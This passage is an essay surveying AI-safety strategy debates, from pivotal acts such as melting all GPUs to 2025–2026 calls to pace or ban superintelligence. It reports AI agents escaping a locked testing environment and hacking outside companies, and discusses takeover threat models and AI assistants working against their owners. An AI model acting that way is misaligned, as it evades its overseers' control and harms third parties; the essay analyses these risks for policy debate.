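Yudkowsky replied that an AI able to make machines that melt GPUs without hurting anyone could, with little extra difficulty, have them melt other things, or credibly show that it could, so the team could deter the government. But he admitted that he saw no realistic way for society to get into this position, even if somebody had solved alignment. He expected that no owner or host government of a big AI laboratory would knowingly go along with a pivotal act, though they would happily keep making AI stronger until it destroyed the world by accident.

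The best he could imagine was that Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI company DeepMind, might form a closed team or make an emergency pact with Singapore's government. He found this much easier to picture than a way of aligning the AI. The questioner doubted that a small state would be enough, because large ones would be tempted to take the AI and furious about the property it had destroyed. Somebody else thought Singapore would be a less inviting target if its ally could melt anything, but wasn't sure how far to trust the idea.

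The questioner also feared that people might solve alignment by some miracle and lose anyway because nobody had worked on the politics. This is a good reason to count the political steps as part of the mechanism, and Yudkowsky agreed that they are part of what makes any such act difficult.

Deterrence answers the objection, but a team that can threaten every government's equipment has become a sort of world government. One commenter thought any real pivotal act would require this. Yudkowsky later asked Critch who controls the drones and whether the regime will stay friendly to its own citizens. Yudkowsky had no better answers for his own example, though he at least chose one that makes the use of force obvious.

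### What would unlock it

"Pending an unlock" describes an end state of a kind, in which AI development stays stopped until somebody unlocks it. Yudkowsky did not specify who could do that or what would justify it. Given why he wanted the act, the natural answer is that people should unlock development once they know how to build a superintelligence that will not kill everyone.

It is hard to see how whoever melted the GPUs would know when it was safe to unlock development. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky writes that humanity has limited time to solve alignment and has to succeed on the first critical try, because a failure with a sufficiently dangerous AI kills everybody. He says that either handicap alone would still pose a terrifying challenge by historical standards. Melting the GPUs removes only the time limit. Whoever unlocks development will still have to switch on a dangerous AI for the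 first time and succeed on that try.

Nobody could run a full-scale trial, so the decision to unlock would have to rest on an argument, and some person or body would have to judge whether that argument is good enough. If the team that melted the GPUs decides, one small group controls, for as long as it likes, whether humanity may have advanced AI. If a council of governments decides, the world still needs the institution that the act was supposed to make unnecessary, and that institution has to make the hardest decision.

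Melting all GPUs has a clear success criterion while the lock holds, since a single working cluster of networked GPUs would show that the act had failed. This criterion is sharper than any Critch offered for the immune system, but it tests only whether the stop has held, so the act could pass every year for two hundred years without anyone making progress on alignment.

### Emulated researchers

Bensinger wanted to find acts that destroy less and, more importantly to him, are easier to align an AGI to carry out. In a comment on *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he suggested using an AGI to build *emulations*, computer simulations of human brains accurate enough to think like the originals. Thousands of very fast copies of the best thinkers could then plausibly monitor AGI projects around the world and intervene locally before anything dangerous happened. He thought this would be more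 targeted than mass destruction of property. He liked this example but asked for far more analysis of such options.

Bensinger was clearer than Yudkowsky about who acts after the AGI has done its work. But "intervene locally" doesn't specify the part that frightens people, which is what the copies would do to a guarded laboratory if the government that owns it refused to stop a dangerous project there. In his end state, monitoring continues for as long as anyone might build a dangerous AGI, or until the copies have solved alignment. As with the immune system, a year without incident would prove little. His proposal and Critch's both rely on monitoring the world's AI projects and stepping in, and they differ chiefly over whether one group should do the monitoring.

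Commenters objected that a computer that can run an emulated human mind can also run an AI at least as capable as a human, so by the time anyone can make emulations, somebody may already have built an AI beyond human level. One participant replied that a limited AI could design special, very fast computers for the emulations, but thought the neuroscience would be harder. Another pointed out that an AI good enough at neuroscience would have to be fairly general, and the proposal was trying to avoid building a general AI.

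Someone suggested that a limited AI could build a system for scanning living tissue, which researchers would test on increasingly complex animals before people. This seems the most careful version, but its proposer said it would probably come too late. Another commenter proposed skipping true emulation and training AIs to imitate the activity of different parts of the brain. Although these imitations would be easier to make, they would be harder to trust, because an emulation appeals by having the mind of a particular person whom others already know.

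### How much time an act would buy

*A Pivotal Act AI might not buy a lot of time* raises an objection that would stand even if all this worked. It assumes that a project has already made humans smarter and that a limited AI has removed all pressure from competitors. The designers of a second, much more powerful AI may still have to hurry because of pressures inside their own project, which the paper calls *internal time pressure*.

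In the comments the author described a more extreme case. With the approval of the United Nations Security Council, someone launches an AI that permanently shuts down all unauthorised projects and guarantees that the builders of the next AI will hit whatever target they aim for. A worldwide electorate chooses the target. All the candidates are good except one, which has a flaw that nobody has noticed. If it won, people would live long, pleasant lives but have fewer and fewer descendants, until humanity died out contentedly after a few dozen generations. The voters have to find the flaw before they decide, under severe internal time pressure.

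The author assumes the hurry in this example without arguing for it, and it is fair to ask why an AI that can stop every competitor can't also give its owners another decade. Still, it is easy to imagine reasons for hurry. The people in charge of the stop would grow old and quarrel. They might fear that one faction was about to seize the AI, or face a public that wanted the medicines a stronger AI could bring. Any of these could turn the unlock into a rushed political decision.

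A commenter objected to the title on the grounds that something that doesn't buy ample time is not a pivotal act. Another replied that Yudkowsky's own example of fifty emulated researchers counts as pivotal even though they might fail. The author still decided that the title was a mistake, because it implied that launching the AI was a good thing, and renamed the post, replacing the term with a reference to shutting down competing projects. One participant concluded that nobody may be able to know in advance whether an act would be pivotal, which a laboratory would want to know before destroying other people's property.

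### The challenge of December 2022

MIRI's leaders wanted other people to have plans too. In December 2022 Rob Bensinger wrote a post on behalf of Yudkowsky and Soares about OpenAI's published plan to use AI systems to help align stronger ones. They disagreed with the approach but praised OpenAI for having a plan and making it public, which they thought was very important. They challenged Anthropic and DeepMind to do the same.

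Yudkowsky had the impression that these two companies had no plan, secret or otherwise. Soares guessed that individuals there had plans or pieces of plans that their organisations had not agreed on. Bensinger admitted in a footnote that they had not shown the companies a draft and might be wrong.

Their reason for wanting plans is one of the better ones in this debate. Although nobody should expect everything to go as planned, writing a plan forces a project to put its crucial assumptions in one place, where people can see whether two of them conflict or new information has overturned one. They accepted that a company might leave some steps abstract, for instance to avoid revealing how to build stronger AI, but they would not accept a promise to build AGI and then be especially careful with it.

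Readers put similar questions to OpenAI. One spent about two hours listing objections and concluded that OpenAI had a plan for making a plan. This reader asked whether OpenAI would sell access to an aligned AGI by the word, offer it to every government as an adviser, or do something else with it. It isn't obvious that selling access or advising governments would stop another company from building a lethal AI. The reader also wanted OpenAI to publish predictions that could prove its assumptions wrong, and to set up a procedure for changing course if they did. In effect, the reader was asking for an end state and a success criterion.

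*OpenAI's alignment plan is not S.M.A.R.T*, another response, uses a management checklist under which a goal should be specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound. It says OpenAI is far from having a realistic plan for solving alignment, and that nobody else has one either.

When someone asked what MIRI's own plan was, Bensinger recommended that the companies at the frontier of AI aim for a pivotal act, and choose the one that is easiest to align among those that suffice to end the acute risk period. This is the act that requires the least dangerous thinking from the AI, though it may look more alarming from outside than some others. For example, an AI that looks for solutions within one field is less dangerous than one that may look anywhere, so its designers should make the wider search rare and visible to its programmers.

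MIRI was not building an AGI, and Bensinger said that it had no organisational plan for solving alignment at the time. It was supporting any idea that offered even a little hope and watching for one that deserved its full effort. This was an honest answer, and it would be unfair to call MIRI hypocritical, because the challenge was addressed to companies that were building AGI.

But the advice gives companies only a rule for choosing a plan, which is to pick the easiest sufficient act. It includes no example of one, and *AGI Ruin* had reported six months earlier that nobody had found a sufficient act that was also safe. A company that followed the rule would still need the act, a way to align the AI and a way to deal with the government if it stepped in. One commenter also thought that saying humanity needs a pivotal act was very different from recommending one to the companies that were pushing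 AI forward. Such an act demands excellent judgment, and the commenter thought those companies had shown bad judgment by working on stronger AI at all.

More companies published plans afterwards. *We read every lab's safety plan so you don't have to* (2025) compares them, and they are fairly detailed about who does what. Anthropic's had a Responsible Scaling Officer and sent high-risk cases to the company's board, and DeepMind's had internal safety councils review any response to a warning sign. Anthropic's May 2025 version committed the company not to train or deploy catastrophically dangerous models without adequate safeguards. In February 2026 Semafor reported, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that Anthropic had weakened this commitment and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Yudkowsky's argument predicts that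 kind of pressure, because a careful company that stops on its own does nothing to stop the others.

### Whether acts and processes are equally vague

The engineer who doubted that an AI could act quickly was surprised that people on LessWrong often dismissed regulation as infeasible but so seldom said the same of pivotal acts. The complaint about feasibility seems fair. Vagueness is more complicated, because the two sides leave out different things. Yudkowsky describes a result that would stop everyone but leaves the steps to an AI that nobody has built. Critch, like the companies with their officers and councils, names actors and some steps but leaves open whether they would stop everyone.

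Someone who defends pivotal acts can argue that it is worse for a plan to leave out the result than the means. Suppose a tenant in the block of forty flats wants every stove gone by October and admits that he hasn't found a contractor who can do it. His neighbours know what they need, so they can ask each contractor whether he could clear forty flats and turn away those who couldn't. Another tenant arranges monthly meetings on fire safety. The meetings may all take place on time without anyone learning that they aren't enough.

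Yudkowsky uses his example of melting all GPUs in the same way. For each suggestion, he asks whether it would keep Facebook's AI laboratory from destroying the world six months later. An AI that argued for good science on Twitter might be good to have, but it would fail this test. Because he has specified the result he needs, he can also work out how capable the AI must be, and from that how dangerous it would be. Critch can't do this for a process until he says what the process must achieve.

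This is a good defence of stating the result, but it doesn't show that the result has to come from one act. Supporters of a treaty can also aim for a world without large clusters of chips, and they can at least say which governments would have to sign.

The defence also leaves out the risk that the contractor, who has never cleared a flat, might burn the building down. An ordinary building firm could test its method on one flat first. Yudkowsky argues that his own side can't do this, because an AI's good behaviour at a safe capability level is weak evidence of how it will behave at a dangerous one, and because people would notice the first failed attempt to burn all GPUs, so nobody would get a thousand.

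Supporters of collective processes can test their approach on a smaller scale. Yudkowsky proposed one such trial when he told Critch to get a ban on gain-of-function research, which makes viruses more dangerous so that scientists can study them. He thought this vastly simpler than spreading devices that could destroy AI hardware anywhere, so if campaigners can't get the ban, that is real evidence against the larger scheme. Supporters of decisive acts have no comparable trial for the act itself. They can judge the research that leads up to it, as MIRI did in late 2020 when it concluded that the research directions it had bet on since 2017 were progressing too slowly. But MIRI learned only about the one missing step it was working on, not whether the political steps were possible.

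A pivotal act is more like a collective route if countries consent to it. One commenter observed that if the whole world agreed to a pivotal act, the result would be regulation with an unusual police force, and that any country outside the agreement would see the policing as an act of war. Their opponent replied that any regulation strong enough to stop people from training AI on networks of home computers also looks fairly authoritarian. The first commenter agreed, and thought all the options were bad.

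## Many useful measures without a single plan

Many people who worry about AI prefer to support a large number of measures that each lower the risk a little. They have no decisive act or finished collective route in mind, and they accept that nobody can yet describe how the effort ends. Critics attacked this position in autumn 2025, after Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book argues that a superintelligence built with anything like present techniques would kill everybody, and it calls for a worldwide halt.

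Will MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found the effective altruism movement, posted a short, mostly critical review on Twitter. He thought a halt was extremely unlikely and could do harm if governments handled it badly. Stopping the leading companies would let others catch up, so there might be more competitors if development resumed before anyone had solved alignment. He also complained that the proposal distracts from technical and governance work that people could do now. Clara Collier made much the same complaint in *More Was Possible*, another review of the book.

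MacAskill had some idea of how things might go well. He expected a period in which AIs are roughly as capable as humans, before anyone builds a strong superintelligence. Humans would first align or control a system slightly below AGI, then use it to help align a true AGI, and so on with more capable systems. If governments wanted to ban something, he suggested banning particular kinds of AI, such as systems trained on long tasks or systems that act very independently.

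### The exchange with Bensinger

In *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Rob Bensinger took MacAskill to be more or less telling governments to sit back, and listed what would have to be true for that to go well. Alignment would have to be easy enough for researchers to solve with the help of AIs too weak to be dangerous, and they would need enough time. The careful companies would have to make no important mistakes, and the careless ones would have to be competent too, or somebody would have to stop them. Whoever ended up with a superintelligence would have to use it wisely. Bensinger doubted that anyone could be more than 90% confident of all this, which leaves at least a 10% chance of ruin, a risk nobody would accept when putting their family on a plane.

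MacAskill replied that he held hardly any of these views. He supported government monitoring of compute, thought it extremely valuable to have the option of slowing AI down later, and admitted that he had worded a sentence about governance poorly. He considered the risk of AI takeover high but not extremely high, "e.g. 1%-40%", and had given his own estimate on a podcast as 1–10%. His strategy was "everything and the kitchen sink", in which people push on most of the many technical and political measures that each help a bit in expectation. These included ways to slow the *intelligence explosion*, the period when AIs speed up AI research itself.

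A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum who favoured a pause replied that such easy wins "aren't in fact wins at all" if the aim is to keep everyone alive. The commenter thought they were very unlikely to reduce the risk to a comfortable 0.1%, and did not expect them to bring it below 50%. On LessWrong, another reader asked how the small measures would add up to a delay of several decades or to an AGI that doesn't kill everyone, and why proposing a plan that would work couldn't be one of the measures. MacAskill had already said that he probably wouldn't respond further.

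The kitchen-sink approach does poorly on the three questions. Individual measures may each have a mechanism. For example, a law that requires companies to report their largest training runs gives particular people a specific duty. But MacAskill's summary gives no mechanism for the whole collection and no end state. A falling risk estimate could serve as a success criterion, but a range from 1% to 40% is too wide for anyone to notice the fall.

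Bensinger pressed hardest on the lack of a criterion for deciding that the approach had failed. Paraphrasing a conversation with someone at MIRI, he complained that people hope AIs will transform alignment research, and each year that this doesn't happen they can say "maybe next year" until the world ends. He asked what result would persuade them that the approach was failing, how early they would get it, and how much time governments would then have to respond. He compared them to people who want to sprint across a minefield without saying which path they think is safe.

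These are good questions, and a supporter of many measures could answer them without giving up their position. For example, they could name a date by which AI assistants must have found and fixed a serious flaw that human researchers had missed, and promise to campaign for a halt if that hasn't happened by then. MacAskill wants to keep the option of slowing down, which almost requires a commitment like this, because an option doesn't help people much if they don't know when they would use it. Nobody in the exchange proposed such a date.

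### Reasons for optimism and plans

Buck Shlegeris runs Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to get safe work out of AIs that may be misaligned. He thought Bensinger's first account of MacAskill was a ridiculous straw man and told him so in a private conversation, which appears in the comments under Bensinger's reply. He said people at MIRI often hear "X will probably be fine because of Y" as a claim that plan Y guarantees X, when Y is often “just some purported feature of the world” rather than a plan. He said they also tend to hear a promise that the speaker's plan will prevent disaster when somebody says only that an argument for disaster ignores a counterargument.

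A doctor who says that a patient will probably recover because the infection is mild is giving an estimate, so it would be odd to object that mildness is a poor treatment plan. The patient can still reasonably ask what the estimate is based on and what happens if it is wrong. Bensinger's five conditions can likewise be read as reasons for optimism instead of steps in a plan. A plan that needed all five would fail if any one of them did, whereas some reasons for optimism can fail and leave the risk higher than MacAskill hoped but still well below certainty.

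Bensinger accepted much of this. He said he had been overconfident about what MacAskill thought and should have posed dilemmas to him instead of guessing. He still thought most readers of the review would have made the same guess, because it barely mentioned how alarming MacAskill found the situation.

Shlegeris's diagnosis clears MacAskill of having a reckless plan, but it doesn't answer the original objection that supporters of collective routes have no plan. If smooth progress and an easy alignment problem are only features of the world, they are not a course of action. A defender can reply that a low enough risk makes a complete plan less necessary. The case for many measures then depends on the risk estimate, and is only as strong as the reasons for thinking that conditions will allow those measures to work.

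Shlegeris gave his own case in *I enjoyed most of IABIED* (2025), a review that recommends the book to the general public although he rejects its thesis. He argued that Yudkowsky and Soares often make the cautious claim that a superintelligence built with techniques like today's would kill everyone, but often drop the condition about techniques. The world that builds a superintelligence may be very different from today's. Superintelligence might be decades away, and by then fairly powerful AIs might have been in use for some time, and researchers would have seen their systems misbehave and do noticeable harm. The book's argument depends on the further premise that none of these differences matters. Shlegeris thinks they offer many chances to reduce the risk and that most effort should go into using them, so he prefers "relatively incremental interventions".

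Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, surveyed the reviews in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) and remarked that he couldn't see Shlegeris say what the differences would be. That is a little unfair, since Shlegeris lists several. But his review doesn't explain how any of them would lead to a particular measure, so it was reasonable to ask for the reasoning behind his preference.

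Bensinger's reply addresses the most important of these differences, the availability of AIs that can help with alignment. He expected slightly superhuman assistants to be as stumped as humans, to be confidently wrong, to visibly get nowhere, or to understand that helping is against their interests and work against their owners. He argued that reliable alignment probably requires a deep new understanding of how minds work, and that an AI clever enough to reach it would probably notice that its goals differ from ours. MacAskill answered that this shows at most that current work may be insufficient. He asked how anyone could be so sure the work would be insufficient, even with AI assistance and extra time, as to conclude that only a worldwide moratorium would reduce the risk at all. The commenter who favoured a pause asked in return why anyone should be confident that the work is sufficient.

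Both can be right, because MacAskill's argument requires only that the measures lower the risk somewhat, while the commenter wants to know whether they lower it enough.

### What ten measures can do

Mowshowitz called the choice between big and small demands "a math problem". He was answering a blogger who argued that even a 1% reduction in risk is worth pursuing, and who compared MIRI to a watchman who rejects every cheap protection against dragons. Mowshowitz replied that this depends on whether the cheap protections work on dragons. No one in the dispute did the calculation, but a simple version shows where they disagree.

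If each measure removes a tenth of the remaining risk, and works regardless of what happens to the others, then n measures reduce a starting risk R to R × 0.9ⁿ. Ten measures would reduce a 30% risk to about 10.5%, and a 95% risk, which stands here for something like MIRI's view, to about 33%.

Getting the risk down to 0.1% takes 55 measures from a start of 30%, and 66 from a start of 95%. The starting risk makes little difference on this model because a tenfold reduction takes as many measures when the risk is low as when it is high. Going from 30% to 1% takes 33 measures, and going from 1% to 0.1% takes another 22. Reaching 0.1% would therefore take several times more measures than a kitchen-sink approach includes, unless some of them are much stronger than the model assumes.

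The commenter's doubt that small measures would bring the risk below 50% is harder to explain, since on these assumptions just seven of them would do so even from 95%. The commenter must think that there are fewer useful measures, that each is weaker, or that the model is wrong.

The model probably overstates how much the measures help when the initial risk is high. Removing a tenth of a 95% risk lowers it by 9.5 percentage points, and it is hard to see how a reporting law could do that if nearly every path leads to disaster. It may be more natural to assume that each measure cuts the *odds* of disaster by a tenth. A 95% risk means odds of 19 to 1 in favour of disaster, and ten such measures reduce them to about 6.6 to 1, which is still a risk of about 87%. The same ten measures would reduce a 30% risk to 13%.

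People in this debate use a *logistic success curve*, an S-shaped curve that relates how well humanity handles the problem to its chance of survival. At the flat bottom of the curve, even large improvements hardly change that chance, while in the steep middle every improvement raises it. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued in *Success without dignity* (2023) that humanity is not stuck at the bottom and that the situation could go many different ways. He thought there was a non-trivial chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the field of AI safety hardly grew and made no surprising discoveries. On that view, extra effort improves humanity's chances more than it would at the bottom of the curve.

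The starting level of risk also affects whether campaigning for a halt is a better use of effort than working on individual measures. Suppose a campaign raises the chance of a halt by two percentage points, and a halt would remove nearly all of the risk. If the risk starts at 95%, the campaign lowers it by about 1.9 points, while a measure that cuts the odds of catastrophe by a tenth lowers it by about 0.5. If the risk starts at 30%, the campaign lowers it by 0.6 points and the measure by about 2.2. So two people who agree about the chances of a halt can still reasonably choose opposite strategies if they disagree about the risk.

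This comparison leaves out how one demand can affect support for another. MacAskill described a conversation with somebody who took the takeover risk very seriously and could have doubled the philanthropic money going into AI safety. This person had come to think that "AI safety" meant stopping AI, considered that a dumb idea, and was annoyed to hear about it. MacAskill suspected that an article by Yudkowsky in *TIME* had given them this impression. One such story is weak evidence about funders in general, although the potential grant was very large. Bensinger doubted that campaigns for monitoring and regulation get in the way of other safety work, unless that work involves building a superintelligence. He also thought that calling a proposal unlikely tends to make it less likely.

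Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, observed in his *Book Review* (2025) that MIRI and the people he calls incrementalists each believe their own message is both true and better public relations. Incrementalists want to keep the trust of academics, companies and officials, while MIRI thinks the public is tired of carefully tested phrases. Neither he nor anyone else in the exchange offered a measurement that would settle which message works better with the public.

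### When the measures fail together

The result depends most on whether the measures are independent. Suppose there is an even chance that some common cause disables all ten at once. A starting risk of 30% then falls only to about 20% on average, compared with 10.5% if the measures were independent, and a starting risk of 95% falls to about 64%. Adding more measures of the same kind helps less and less, and can never bring the risk below 15% in the first case or 47.5% in the second, because there is a 50% chance that none of them works. The 47.5% figure is close to the floor the commenter expected.

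| Starting risk | Ten independent measures | Ten measures with an even chance that all fail | Lowest risk that any number of such measures can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.7% | 3.4% | 2.5% |
| 30% | 10.5% | 20% | 15% |
| 95% | 33% | 64% | 47.5% |

Reducing the risk from 30% to 0.1% would require the chance of all the measures failing together to be below 1 in 300, and political predictions are rarely that certain.

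There are several likely reasons the measures could fail together. Shlegeris himself wrote that many of the reasons for hope require every company with dangerous models to carry out safety measures competently, and that it is very unclear whether they will. If a race leads all the companies to cut the same corners, then testing before release, internal monitoring and security against theft all weaken at the same time. Bensinger complained that companies make nice-sounding promises and roll them back as soon as they become inconvenient. He also thought that the patches researchers apply to today's models are unlikely to hold for a superintelligence. Those patches could fail together too, since a sufficiently capable AI may get past all of them for the same reason.

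Measures can also help one another, which the model leaves out. An extra year and good tools for looking inside AI systems are each worth more when researchers have both. A supporter of the kitchen sink should therefore care more about how the measures depend on each other than about how many there are. For example, a law that a court enforces, a technical method that works even if its users aren't conscientious, and a treaty with inspectors would fail for different reasons.

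MacAskill and his critics thus disagree about how high the risk is now, how low it has to go, and whether the measures would fail independently of one another. He asks whether a measure helps in expectation, while the commenter asks whether the result would be acceptable. These standards are compatible, since someone can work to bring a risk down to 10% while saying that no company has the right to impose a risk of 10%. Shlegeris, for example, holds that everyone should demand an extremely low probability of extinction from AI developers, and also that incremental work is the best use of effort. Judged by whether they help in expectation, measures that fall far short of the card-deck standard for a pivotal event can be well worth having.

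### Muddling through

People often improve things without agreeing on an end state. The classic defence of doing so is "The Science of 'Muddling Through'" (1959) by the American political scientist Charles Lindblom. According to Lindblom, officials facing complex problems compare a few policies that differ slightly from the present one, choose among them, see what happens and choose again. He argued that they cannot rank every value at stake, survey every possible policy and pick the one that serves those values best, because they lack the information and the time, and because people do not know how they rank their values until they face a particular choice.

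One advantage of working without a single plan is that people can agree on a measure without agreeing on its purpose. Lindblom's example was old-age insurance in the United States. Liberals in Congress wanted to extend it to strengthen federal welfare programmes, and conservatives to reduce the unions' demands for private pensions. Compute monitoring could work in the same way. MacAskill supports it because he wants society to have more options, and Bensinger because he wants a halt. If they had to agree on an end state first, they would lose a measure that both favour.

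Lindblom also thought that small steps protect against lasting mistakes. An official who changes little can use past experience to predict the effects, test those predictions at each new step, and often correct errors fairly quickly. Commercial aviation became very safe in roughly this way. Investigators studied each crash and regulators changed rules, without needing a design for a completely safe aeroplane.

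After every crash, there were people left to study it. The method assumes that errors can be corrected, and the objectors deny that this will hold for the error that matters most. Bensinger described AI companies as stumbling into a mishap, finding an easy fix and carrying on until the next one, which is fine while the mishaps are small. To show why small steps do not help, he imagined a ruler who feels safe from a coup because he gives his general only one new soldier a day. Every day the general appears loyal. But his behavior while he can't seize power is a poor guide to what he will do when he can, and if the ruler has misjudged him, he won't get to correct the policy the next day.

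Supporters of gradual work can answer that many errors come before the moment after which nobody can correct anything, and that correcting them may change what happens then. Collier argued that slow and continuous progress would allow more than one attempt. Mowshowitz disagreed, because even the "slow" progress of recent years is remarkably fast, but he thought that a period of years with AIs between ordinary and exceptional human ability was a major source of hope. Lindblom's defence applies to that period but not to the moment when correction becomes impossible, and nobody knows exactly when that moment comes.

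Lindblom also conceded that people who move by small steps may overlook an excellent policy simply because no chain of small steps leads to it. A halt may be such a policy, and a government can at least lift it if the danger turns out to be smaller than the book claims. But MacAskill worried that people persuaded by the book might make the wrong trade-offs, such as centralising AI development so intensely that a group of people becomes more likely to seize power.

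## Calls to pace or prohibit advanced AI, 2025 and 2026

The worldwide halt that MacAskill thought extremely unlikely soon gained many public supporters. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, published the Statement on Superintelligence, whose signatories want a ban. In July 2026 employees of AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", and six technology executives signed an accord with President Trump. Critics have complained that such texts lack a mechanism, whether they want stricter measures or fewer.

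### A ban without an enforcer

The signatories of the one-sentence Statement want a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reports over 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates, religious leaders, and public figures from the left and the right. One signatory explained in Asia Times that the signatories were asking for a global ban rather than the temporary pause that campaigners had requested in 2023.

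The Statement has an end state of a sort, because the ban lasts until scientists and the public agree to lift it, and is permanent if they never do. But nobody has the job of deciding whether they agree. A scientific consensus might mean a survey in which 90% of AI researchers expect superintelligence to be safe, or a report by an international panel, and the two could easily have different results. Public support is a little easier to test. In the organisers' own polling, reported by the blog reallyducksoup (2025), 64% agreed with the Statement and 5% supported the status quo.

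The signatories don't ask any particular government to pass a law, and they don't say who would inspect data centres or what would happen to a country that carried on. The call would clearly have failed if somebody built superintelligence before the conditions held. But many of the signatories fear that this could kill everyone, so they need an earlier warning sign, such as a company training a model above some agreed size.

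Dean Ball, an analyst at the Foundation for American Innovation and lead writer of the White House's AI Action Plan, called the Statement counterproductive and silly, as Mowshowitz reported in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. Ball said that any version specific enough to put into practice “would not feel nice to sign”. Yudkowsky, who wants a halt, made much the same complaint to Critch in 2022, arguing that vagueness makes coercion sound gentle.

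In an interview with Robert Wiblin, Ball put the chance of general superintelligence within 20 years at 80–90%. But he did not think rogue AI was the main concern, and he preferred layered technical defences and private governance to heavy regulation. Because he sees the danger that way, he has less need of an end state.

Metaverse Imagen's *Should We Ban Artificial Superintelligence?*, an unsigned and not very authoritative account, summarises a reply from Max Tegmark, the physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute. Without defining superintelligence, Tegmark would require a company to demonstrate that its system can't teach terrorists to make biological weapons, overthrow the government or escape human control, much as drug companies have to run clinical trials.

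That would be a mechanism, because a regulator could refuse permission to any company that failed to make its case. But it differs from the Statement's proposal because it replaces scientific consensus and public consent with a regulator's approval, and some of the people who signed the Statement might not have signed it. A national regulator would also have no power over a laboratory abroad.

### Tools for slowing down later

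On 28 July 2026 the employees made a more modest request, that the US government support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools with which people could “deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development”. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that senior executives were among the employees. A few days later Willison (2026) put their number at 1,324 and listed some of the best-known, including OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence, and Amodei.

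They want these tools partly because a company that slows down alone loses ground to the others. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which all would be better off if everyone held back, but each does better by continuing, regardless of what the others do. A week before the letter appeared, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, including the AI platform Hugging Face. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said afterwards that developers might have to pace AI to give society time to prepare.

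Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, strongly endorsed the request and would have gone somewhat further. He pointed out that the signatories want to prepare for coordination and do not ask anyone to change pace now. They therefore want tools, and decisions about using them would come later. The request could have set a clear test of success, such as whether a year later inspectors had a reliable way to verify that a rival had slowed down, but it lists no tools and sets no deadline.

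Within days, others began to supply the missing details. Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, thought pacing should have two parts. First, somebody would specify the level of automation at which AI research is likely to pose severe risks. Then, if a company passed that level, the government would give it incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI.

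*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, listed steps the United States could take in advance, including getting the government better information about automated research and speeding up work on technologies for verifying agreements between countries that don't trust each other. Every measure had to be cheap or useful even if automated research never became dangerous, and none could create a regulator that a few companies might exploit. Fist and Khan weren't certain that pacing would do more good than harm, yet they explained how it would work in more detail than the people who had asked for it. The weak point is the incentives, which a company that expects to win the race can turn down.

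### Amodei's three steps

Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the slowdown should begin, for two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because AI systems were helping to build their successors, and the attack on Hugging Face showed how a misaligned swarm of agents could behave. He worried that within 6–12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers.

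He proposed that every frontier AI company give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where competition law is an obstacle. Democratic governments would also try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access.

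Of the four texts, this one comes closest to being a plan, because each step has an actor and one of those actors had started. The evaluators also make compliance testable, since they can report a company that breaks its promises. There is no such test for the pace. Amodei wanted companies to take “adequate time” to align and safeguard their models, but a company could call either three weeks or three years adequate.

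Anthropic's CEO made clear that pacing does not mean halting, but his intended end state is harder to identify. *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express describes his four levels of coordination with China, which rise from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. A full pause could be the stable period that MIRI wanted in 2017, but TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* reported that he thought an agreement on one "unlikely".

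Amodei hoped to gain an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability. This would be difficult unless China also slows down. In November he estimated that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, as Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reported. If the Americans delay by a year and the Chinese do not, the Americans will lose their lead. Amodei proposes widening it with export controls on chips and measures against copying American models.

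The New Indian Express criticised this combination using a model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, in which two rivals race while unsure how valuable winning is and how bad losing control would be. In one of its four scenarios, the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to catch up. In the model, that scenario ends when the laggard comes to fear catastrophe more, and cutting its chip supply doesn't end it. The newspaper counted three paragraphs on chips in the essay and one sentence on sharing incident data with Beijing. The model is a simplification, and a very large lead would presumably still give the leader some time, but the criticism suggests that Amodei neglected the part of his third step most likely to change China's behaviour.

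Verification is the other difficulty. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 covered nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but not underground, because inspectors could not detect underground tests from a distance. From outside, a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same as one where an AI is answering users' questions. Embedded evaluators solve much of this problem in companies that let them in, but nobody has proposed a way to embed them in a Chinese laboratory that refuses.

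Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis quickly expressed support, and Altman promised that OpenAI would accept evaluators too. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* noted that neither Altman nor Musk had endorsed the whole plan. The two governments that mattered most, the US and China, were hostile. Alberto reported in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump refused a slowdown on the grounds that “whoever wins AI wins”, and that China's *Global Times* called the essay an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance.

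### The accord of September 2026

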